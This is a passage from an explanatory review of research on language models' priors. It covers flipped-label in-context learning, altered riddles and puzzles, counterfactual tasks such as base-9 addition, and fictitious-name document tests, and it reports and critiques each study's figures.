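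Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels in the demonstrations usually make models less sure of the correct label. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability that each model gave to the correct label, for every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt. When a model could do a task with correct labels, replacing them with random ones almost always lowered this probability. Accuracy often changed less, although for some LLaMA models it fell close to chance.

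They offered several reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little effect. Accuracy can stay the same while a model's confidence drops, and random labels do more damage as the number of demonstrations rises above the 16 used in the earlier study. Only one of the models in that study had more than 20 billion parameters, and some already scored near guessing level on some tasks, which left little room to do worse.

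Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked the models who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. This contradicts the strict reading of the 2022 result, that models never learn a new connection between texts and labels from a prompt.

Their models could also follow flipped labels more often than chance, which the researchers presented as evidence against the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. But the models stayed less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. They learned arbitrary labels ("A" and "B") more slowly than ordinary labels and faster than flipped ones, as expected if the prior helps with ordinary labels, is neutral for arbitrary ones and conflicts with the examples when labels are flipped.

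The link with size was mixed. On film reviews, the gap in uncertainty between ordinary and flipped labels shrank from 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to 0.17 for the 70-billion version. On news topics it grew from 0.75 to 1.00. (These are differences in entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers.)

Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome a prior, because performance on flipped labels levelled off before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. These results are good evidence about those models and prompt lengths, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Performance that improves more and more slowly can look flat over a short range, and later models accept prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

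When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models tended to follow whichever kind came last.

### The "semantic override rate"

The strongest claim that small models cannot flip the meanings of labels comes from *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025). The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, news topics, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations, with either correct or inverted labels.

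Krishna Kumar's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and dataset. The rate is formally the probability that, under inverted demonstrations, a prediction matches both the true label and the label given by the inverted rule. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the inverted one is NEG, so no prediction can match both. The rate would therefore be zero whether a model followed the inverted rule perfectly, ignored it or guessed.

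The datasets with three or four labels have the same problem. For these, Krishna Kumar moved every label one place around a cycle, so the true and inverted labels always differ. The rate is therefore zero by definition, and repeating the experiment across models and datasets adds no evidence.

The paper's introduction describes the override rate differently, as the share of predictions that are correct under the inverted rule. That would be a sensible measure, and Krishna Kumar reports it under the name "prompt alignment". For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompt alignment was 52.6% on film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and 51.6% on longer reviews from IMDB.

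Because there are only two labels and unreadable answers were left out, this share is 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. The table shows it for six of the models on SST-2, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
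| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

Most of these models gave the inverted answer more often as demonstrations were added, and the share was still rising when the study stopped at eight demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 32. A share near 50% could mean that the demonstrations only confused the model, but this is a less natural explanation for the base Llama model's 62.6%, or for its 65.4% on hate speech. None of the models flipped reliably. The data support the claim that eight demonstrations usually aren't enough, but not the much stronger claim that small models cannot flip.

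The prompts also made flipping harder. Each began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, even when the demonstrations reversed the labels, so a model that labeled a positive review POS was following the instruction. Wei and colleagues used a plain format that marked only the input and the output, so the tasks in the two studies differed.

The results loosely fit the earlier finding on instruction tuning. On four of the five two-label datasets, demonstrations with inverted labels shifted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B more than the instruction-tuned version. Model size had no consistent effect. Among the Gemma models on SST-2, inverted labels shifted the 4-billion-parameter model less than both the smaller and the larger one.

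### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* that even very small models learn something from flipped labels. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They flipped the labels on 16 datasets and gave the models up to 32 demonstrations. Every model gave the flipped answers more often with demonstrations than without.

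These results contradict the claim that models of this size ignore flipped labels, but the models may not have given the flipped answer most of the time. A model that starts by following word meanings scores very low when the flipped labels count as correct, so it can improve a lot and still be wrong on most items. Bigelow and colleagues' result for swapped sentiment labels also suggests a strong prior that demonstrations can shift.

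Small models can also follow the labels in a prompt too closely. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on labeling short descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt used both labels. Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight and 0% with all eight.

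Liu then labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five short words, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The four models tested gave these words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability for the next answer, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this is inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because a mixture of nonsense labels provides no information about which animals are dogs. However, the labels are strong evidence about which words count as answers, since someone who saw eight items labelled from a short list of odd words would reasonably expect the next label to come from the same list.

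On this reading, Liu's result agrees with Min and colleagues' result. A few demonstrations are enough to show a model which words to answer with, but not enough to change how it interprets a familiar word.

Instruction tuning seems to preserve the basic ability to learn arbitrary labels. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models learn such labels and found that the components that retrieve labels in a base model still do so after instruction tuning.

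*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a different kind of test on the largest recent models in this group of studies, which read both images and text and include Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The models had to name a colour or count something in images that contradicted what they had learned about the world. Without demonstrations, they gave many correct counts almost no probability. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the correct answers and hardly changed performance on ordinary images. The words kept their usual meanings throughout, so the results show that demonstrations can overcome a strong expectation about what an image contains, but not that they can change what a word means.

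Apparently no one has published a flipped-label test of the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026. Older results don't clearly predict how these models would perform, because in PaLM greater size increased the tendency to follow flipped labels while instruction tuning reduced it, and developers have since changed both model scale and post-training.

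## When a new problem looks like a well-known one

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. Language models often still answer that the horse is named Friday.

In a flipped-label test, a model can see dozens of demonstrations that contradict its prior, but an altered riddle may contain only a single word that does, while nearly every other word supports the famous version. An advantage of altered riddles is that researchers know in advance which wrong answer to look for.

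### Riddles without a trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, released in June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied and a literal answer was enough. In one original, three girls share an umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas.

Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six items each, with no time limit.

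| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, while people did much better on them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the originals and the lowest on the altered versions.

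Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses and classified their reasoning as inventive (wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick) or literal. A human coder checked 240 responses and mostly agreed. The models used inventive reasoning in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% came from reading the riddle too literally. The inventive category is broader than intrusion errors because it would also include new tricks that a model made up, so 90.8% isn't the share of wrong answers that came from the famous version.

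To test memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues measured how closely each model could reproduce the rest of each original riddle from its opening words. When a model's completion was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. A general lack of ability would lower both odds. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if models gave the memorised answer to both versions.

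Memorising a riddle doesn't necessarily stop a model from answering an altered version correctly, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, the highest share of any model. But Claude scored only 34.6% on the altered riddles, while Gemini scored 86.0%.

The comparison with people is less even than it looks, because the researchers discarded responses from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no remembered answer to mislead them. A closer parallel to the models would be Luchins's subjects, who missed the easy method for a water-jar problem after practising on five similar ones.

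The scoring was also generous. In the version of the cowboy riddle the models saw, the day was Sunday and the cowboy stayed one night. The explanation that he rode a horse named Sunday and left on a Monday counted as correct under the permissive answer key. That explanation is logically possible, but it is also the behaviour the study was designed to detect. Models therefore looked for a trick more often than their accuracy suggests, in 49.7% of their responses to altered riddles. Scoring with a stricter key, which allowed only the intended answers, widened the gap between the two conditions.

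Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, but they describe turning it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept hitting a time limit. They left the other eight models at their default settings. If any of those eight reason by default, the settings could explain some of the differences between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop is the result that most needs checking.

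### Keeping the logic and changing the setting

A model may also fail an easier version of a famous puzzle because it can't solve the easier problem in any wording. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by writing the easier problem twice, once in the words of the famous puzzle and once in a new setting.

One of their puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof uses remainders. Divided by 3, the numbers 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one chameleon from two of the groups and adds two to the third. Adding 2 has the same effect on a remainder as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together and stay different.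 If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would both be empty and have equal remainders, which is impossible.

The easy version, which the researchers call an "unpuzzle", starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can then pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The new setting has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. The solution is the same, but a model is unlikely to have seen the text before.

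Malek and colleagues made 97 unpuzzles by hand. All ten models they tested did worse on these than on the famous puzzles. The gap ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (87.6% on the famous puzzles against 74.2% on the unpuzzles) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.4% against 17.5%). o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also drafted versions of 64 of the puzzles in a new setting, which the researchers checked.

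| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version, famous wording | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The puzzles in the last two columns have the same logic, so the difference between the columns shows how much resembling a famous puzzle lowers a model's score. Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. For GPT-4o, most of the shortfall on the easy puzzles disappeared. For o3, the gain was 5 points, which is about three puzzles and could be chance.

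In the new setting, o1 still missed 41% of the problems, which Malek and colleagues had designed to be obvious. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes or the result of unclear questions. Others may still come from the prior, because a model could recognise the chameleon puzzle in its football version and apply the old proof.

Four annotators also checked the models' solutions for material from the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 made an intrusion error in the strict sense, reaching a wrong answer by giving the original puzzle's solution almost unchanged.

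Sometimes a model gave the correct answer but still reasoned from the old solution. For the easy chameleon problem, o1 worked out a remainder argument, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. That doesn't follow, because an outcome can still be impossible even if one argument fails to rule it out. The answer "yes" was right, but o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons, a gap that scoring only the final answers would have missed.

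### Larger drops and harder comparisons

The biggest losses are on RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They asked 17 people to collect simple problems, mostly brain teasers and children's arithmetic, and to change each one slightly so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

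On 158 pairs of text problems, o1's score fell from 86.1% to 29.9% and DeepSeek-R1's from 86.5% to 22.7%. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 points.

Part of this may reflect a different expectation, that a question has an answer. Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, and the models almost never identified them as unsolvable. On these, o1 scored 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. Even without these problems, o1 scored about 34% on the altered set and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%, still far below their scores on the originals.

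RoR-Bench does not include versions of its altered problems in a new setting, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in performance comes from their resemblance to well-known problems and how much from the altered problems themselves. A question with an easily missed change may be hard even for a model that has never seen the original.

Results on a smaller set of 57 image problems, many of them well-known optical illusions, give a hint about why models give the familiar answer to an altered question. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 did best on the original questions and worst on the altered ones, with GPT-4.5 falling from 91.2% to 17.9%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that these OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the illusion. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually didn't identify it, and its score fell less, from 63.2% to 38.2%. Recognising the illusion seems to have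 helped models answer the original questions but made them more likely to get the altered ones wrong.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. According to the paper, the leading models were close to perfect on the classics. On the variants, graded by human judges, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

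Some of the errors are unmistakable. In one classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between rooms, and the safe one contains lions that haven't eaten for three years and so must be dead. In a variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions' room, justifying the old answer with the false claim that after three days they would be "dead or extremely weak".

Other items are less fair. In one variant, a man's dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet and without using the bridge. The official answer is that the dog is bald. The judges accepted only the official answer, even when another explanation was plausible, so a model that said the river was frozen would be marked wrong. The errors therefore include both intrusions and plausible answers that differ from the official one, so the scores are a poor guide to how common intrusions are.

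In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a problem that isn't based on a famous one. They gave the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers changed only the two numbers, keeping both at 7 or below, and ran each version at least 30 times.

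GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. To check that the models had the necessary skills, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the problem's first sentence but asked simpler questions. The models reliably worked out how many girls there are in total with every pair of numbers, although the answer is the same number as in the original problem. They also reliably answered how many brothers Alice's sister has, which requires understanding basic family relations. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models could handle each basic operation but failed to recognise the same problem structure when the numbers changed.

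This result is clear evidence of unstable reasoning but weaker evidence about priors. No well-known version of the Alice problem has a fixed answer that the models could be repeating, so the swings between versions don't show which priors the models had learned. The swings could reflect number patterns in the training data, or the models may just lack a reliable method.

The Alice problems later became well known. An earlier version of the paper circulated from 2024, and Nezhurina and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on problems published before and after the model's release. They take the difference as evidence that the older problems had leaked into its training data. They also showed that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from near-zero to strong performance after training on such problems. The other altered puzzles are public too, so a later model could score well on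 any of these problems because it reads more carefully or because it has learned the altered versions as well.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to notice that a detail has changed. Comparisons between models suggest that this helps. On the full set of unpuzzles, o3 did best, and o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the models that don't reason at length. In the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed.

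But o3 is also newer than GPT-4o and differs from it in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. RoR-Bench also tests two models with and without long reasoning. On the altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with long reasoning and 26.8% without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. Long reasoning improved both models' scores on the original problems but made little difference on the altered ones.

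*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) found that reasoning could make a model's answers worse. Its test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. One is based on the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this answer as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway.

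To separate such cases from simple misreading, Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the problem's conditions into account. The table shows how often each model's responses did this on the altered puzzles and how often its final answer was right.

| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Noticed the conditions, off | Noticed the conditions, on |
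|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The two Qwen models identified the conditions more often with reasoning on, but answered correctly far less often. Even when Qwen3-32B identified the conditions, it answered incorrectly 62% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 26% with reasoning off. So these models' errors arose after they had identified the conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lost accuracy, partly because it missed conditions. Reasoning did not affect Gemini 2.5 Flash.

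The results on mathematics were similar but weaker. Jang and colleagues altered 34 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these problems from 43.4% to 29.6% and Qwen3-235B's from 42.7% to 20.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4 and 6 points, less than the margin of error. Qwen3-32B also missed the conditions more often when it reasoned, so some of its errors were misreadings.

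The researchers then limited how long Qwen3-32B could reason before it had to answer.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The more Qwen3-32B reasoned, the better it did on the original problems and the worse it did on the altered ones. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it compares the same model on the same problems with different amounts of reasoning. The altered problems weren't too hard for the model, since it solved about half of them when it had to stop reasoning early.

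To see whether the familiar solution was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a response with two worked solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. Using a standard measure of text similarity, they calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share rose as the reasoning went on.

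A possible explanation follows from the Bayesian account of prompts. A model's reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. Once the model has written a step from the famous solution, that step is further evidence that the problem is the famous one, and later steps become more likely to follow that solution. Jang and colleagues did not test this, and say they don't know which part of the training of reasoning models causes the behaviour.

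The results have some weaknesses. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a model that fails on one idea can lose many points. For the mathematics problems, a small OpenAI model proposed the changes, another, o4-mini, filtered them, and a human mathematician reviewed the rest. But o4-mini solved only 19% of the altered AIME problems, which raises some doubt about the answer key.

Jang and colleagues' problems also have no version in a new setting, and the unpuzzle results show why that matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons at length, scored 17 points lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on easy puzzles in their famous wording. It also scored 22 points lower on the easy puzzles in a new setting, where there was no famous text to recall. For that pair of models, long reasoning seems to go with lower scores on easy problems in general. Some of the harm from reasoning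 that Jang and colleagues measured could be of this kind, although their paragraph comparison suggests that the familiar solution played a part.

These reasoning results come from models from 2024 and 2025, and they vary a lot between models. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 30 points lower on the puzzles but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no lower, so longer reasoning doesn't inevitably do harm. Training also matters, and developers have changed it since. Fascendini and colleagues tested models from 2026, but without extended reasoning. Running each model on their 30 pairs with and without it would be a good test of its effect.

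### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

Someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have made a mistake. Suppose that for every person who alters the cowboy riddle on purpose, four misremember it. Answering "the horse is named Friday" would then give most of these people what they wanted. On this view, the familiar answer is a sensible guess about what the user meant, and it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question.

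Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational if nearly all riddles have one. They reply that the models still didn't check whether this riddle needed a trick. That describes the behaviour fairly, but their experiment can't distinguish a model that overlooks "Monday" from one that silently corrects it. The human results don't help, because people who had never heard the riddle had no original to correct it to.

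The new settings used by Malek and colleagues don't show whether a model takes the changed detail for a misprint or accepts it and still follows the old method. Football fans who change clubs don't resemble any famous text, so a model has no reason to suspect a misprint and should do better under either explanation. The solutions are more informative than the scores. In the chameleon problem, o1 used the new number, 15, in its calculation, so it can't have taken the number for a misprint, but it still followed the old method.

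Correcting the question is reasonable in some of the variants by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two collide. The official answer is zero, since all the ants go the same way. But nobody can pick at random from one option, and the phrase reads like a garbled copy of the classic puzzle, in which each ant picks a direction at random. One model's response included this interpretation explicitly and gave the classic answer, 3/4. Counting that response as a reasoning failure seems harsh.

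Yan and colleagues tested the misprint explanation by adding a line to the prompt saying that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow them literally. If the models had only been correcting misprints, this line should have removed most of the gap, but the average gap shrank only from 52 points to 47. The line helped o1 more, raising its score on altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, a gain of only 11 points against a 56-point gap. DeepSeek-R1 gained less than 4 points.

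That rules out typos as the main explanation on RoR-Bench, provided that the models treated the line as true. Jang and colleagues found cases where a model did not accept a puzzle's text as written. One of their puzzles states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Neither that statement nor the phrase "permanently infertile" could plausibly be a typing error.

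Reasoning may still do a good part of its harm by leading the model to treat the problem's wording as a possible error. Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. The most effective version raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, about the same as with reasoning off. On altered problems from another mathematics collection, the same hint raised accuracy from 30.6% to 40.5%, compared with 47.1% with reasoning off. The hint restored much of the accuracy lost to long reasoning, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

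## When familiar tasks come with changed rules or unfamiliar names

In a counterfactual task, researchers change one of the usual assumptions of a known task, for example by telling the model to "assume that all numbers are in base 9". A changed word in a riddle could be a misprint, but here the prompt states the change explicitly. A model that gives the ordinary answer has therefore either missed the new rule or failed to apply it.

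A milder change keeps the rules and replaces only the names. Researchers might give a model a text about a real company, then the same text with an invented company and people and different dates. The task requires the same reasoning, but the model can no longer use anything it learned about the company in training.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks, each with an ordinary version and at least one counterfactual version. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The best-known task is adding two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.

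Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. When you add 56 and 27, the units 6 and 7 make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. A model that reverts to base 10 outputs 83, which is an intrusion error.

Some sums are written the same way in base 9 and base 10. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both, because neither column reaches nine. About a quarter of all two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, so a test that included them would mark a model correct on those sums even if it ignored the instruction to use base 9.

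The other tasks follow the same plan. For each one, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question that a model can answer correctly only if it has understood the new rule.

| Task | Usual assumption | Changed assumption | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Python numbers list items from 0 | "ThonPy", an invented language, numbers them from 1 | Run very simple code, such as looking up a list item |
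| Chess openings | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swap places | Say where the knights and bishops start |
| Guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings have a different tuning | Name the first three notes on each string |
| Drawing with code | The object is upright | The object is rotated or upside down | Draw a line at the top of the picture as well |
| Logic | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | Choose which of two premises is true |

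The models usually passed the checks and did better than chance on most of the changed tasks. But they did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions, and this was true of GPT-4 even when it was prompted to reason step by step. The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* reports that GPT-4's accuracy was over 95% in base 10 and under 20% in base 9.

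Wu and colleagues conclude from these gaps that the models have some abstract ability but often rely on narrower procedures that work only under the usual conditions. MIT News went further, describing "a lack of generalizable addition ability". The more cautious reading fits the results better. Guessing would almost never produce a correct two-digit sum, and adding in base 10 would never do so when the base-9 and base-10 answers differ. Any score clearly above zero on such sums therefore reflects some ability to add in base 9.

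The gap also appears when the changed task isn't new to the model. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and the swapped chess pieces occur in Chess 960, a real variant of the game. The gap depends on how much more often the training text uses the ordinary version.

The scores don't show whether the models reverted to base 10 or tried the new procedure and made mistakes for lack of practice. Telling these apart would require counting the wrong answers that would be correct in base 10, such as 83.

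Webb and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that some of these failures come from difficulty carrying out the new procedure. Other researchers had altered analogy problems to make them less like the training data, and had taken models' failures as a sign that they were mimicking that data. Webb and colleagues report that language models that can write and run code can solve these altered problems, and argue that the models' analogical reasoning doesn't depend on just copying training data.

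Writing a correct program for a changed task is good evidence that a model understands the change, but weaker evidence that it could do the task without code, because the program can convert the task into a familiar one. For example, a program can add 56 and 27 in base 9 by converting them to 51 and 25 in base 10, adding those to get 76, and converting the result back to 84. The model then needs to know how to convert between bases, but never has to add in base 9 itself.

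### When the wall is the player

A sum in base 9 requires the model to apply one new rule for a few steps, while a game can require it to follow an unfamiliar rule for a whole sequence of moves.

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are words on the board that the player can push around. Walls block the way only while the words WALL, IS and STOP are in a row, so the player can remove that rule by pushing one of the words out of line. If the row reads WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls. The player wins by bringing whatever is YOU to whatever is WIN.

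In *Code over Words* (January 2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues use the game to measure what they call "semantic inertia", a model's failure to suppress an association from training, such as "lava is dangerous", when the rules in the prompt contradict it.

They generated three kinds of levels. In the first, the words behave as expected, so walls block movement and keys open doors. In the second, the rules contradict ordinary meanings, as in LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU. In the third, the player has to rewrite the rules partway through, for instance by making walls passable to escape. Each model received the map as text characters and a list of the rules in force, and had to give its complete sequence of moves.

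| | Familiar rules | Contradictory rules | Rules that change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

The first two columns come from 45 paired levels each. Claude's and Gemini's scores fell by 44 and 49 points on the levels with strange rules, while people's scores fell by 13. If the human drop roughly reflects how much harder those levels are, the extra difficulty explains only part of the models' drop.

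The comparison has weaknesses. The models got no feedback from the board, so one wrong early move could ruin an otherwise sensible plan. DeepSeek's reasoning also reached its length limit on the two harder kinds of level, so some of its failures may be unfinished attempts. Xu and colleagues don't report how many failed plans treated a wall as an obstacle after the rules had made it the player, which would be the direct evidence of inertia.

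Their second experiment comes closer to measuring the conflict itself. They wrote 45 situations in which the rules favoured one move and ordinary associations favoured another, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the two moves. The score is

ΔP = P(move that follows the rules) − P(move that follows the association)

A model that gave the first move a probability of 30% and the second 48% would score −0.18. A negative score means that the model gave the higher probability to the move favored by the association.

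| Model family and sizes | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (160 million, 1.4 billion, 12 billion) | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Qwen (0.6 billion, 8 billion, 32 billion) | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 (1 billion, 8 billion, 70 billion) | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

In all three families, larger models scored lower. Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern, called inverse scaling, to the stronger associations that larger models have absorbed. When the team wrote the rules as code, larger models scored higher in all three families.

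The explanation is plausible, but the smallest models' scores are a reason for caution. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters can hardly be working out which moves are allowed under unfamiliar game rules, yet it scores better than Llama 3 with 70 billion. A small model could get a positive score for some other reason, such as a bias toward one of the direction words. The difference between the two larger Llama models is also only 0.03, measured on 45 situations.

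Larger models also did no worse when they played the game. On the 45 levels with contradictory rules, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters solved three and the 7-billion version solved one. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the larger model solved nine and the smaller one three. A larger model may have stronger learned associations but also be better at the planning a level requires, and better planning seems to have had the larger effect in actual play.

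The flipped-label tests on PaLM also favoured size, since its larger versions followed the strange labels more readily.

### Real documents and invented ones

Changing the names in a problem should make no difference to anyone who solves it by reasoning. GSM-Symbolic (2024) applied this idea to school mathematics by turning 100 word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. The paper reported that every model tested lost accuracy when only the numbers changed, and suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

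The evidence did not fully support that conclusion. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, especially if they are larger. The original problems were also public, so memorised answers may have inflated the old scores.

In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues applied the same method to longer texts and newer models. They wrote twelve questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects, including the Apollo programme and Toyota, for a total of 1,200 tasks. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.

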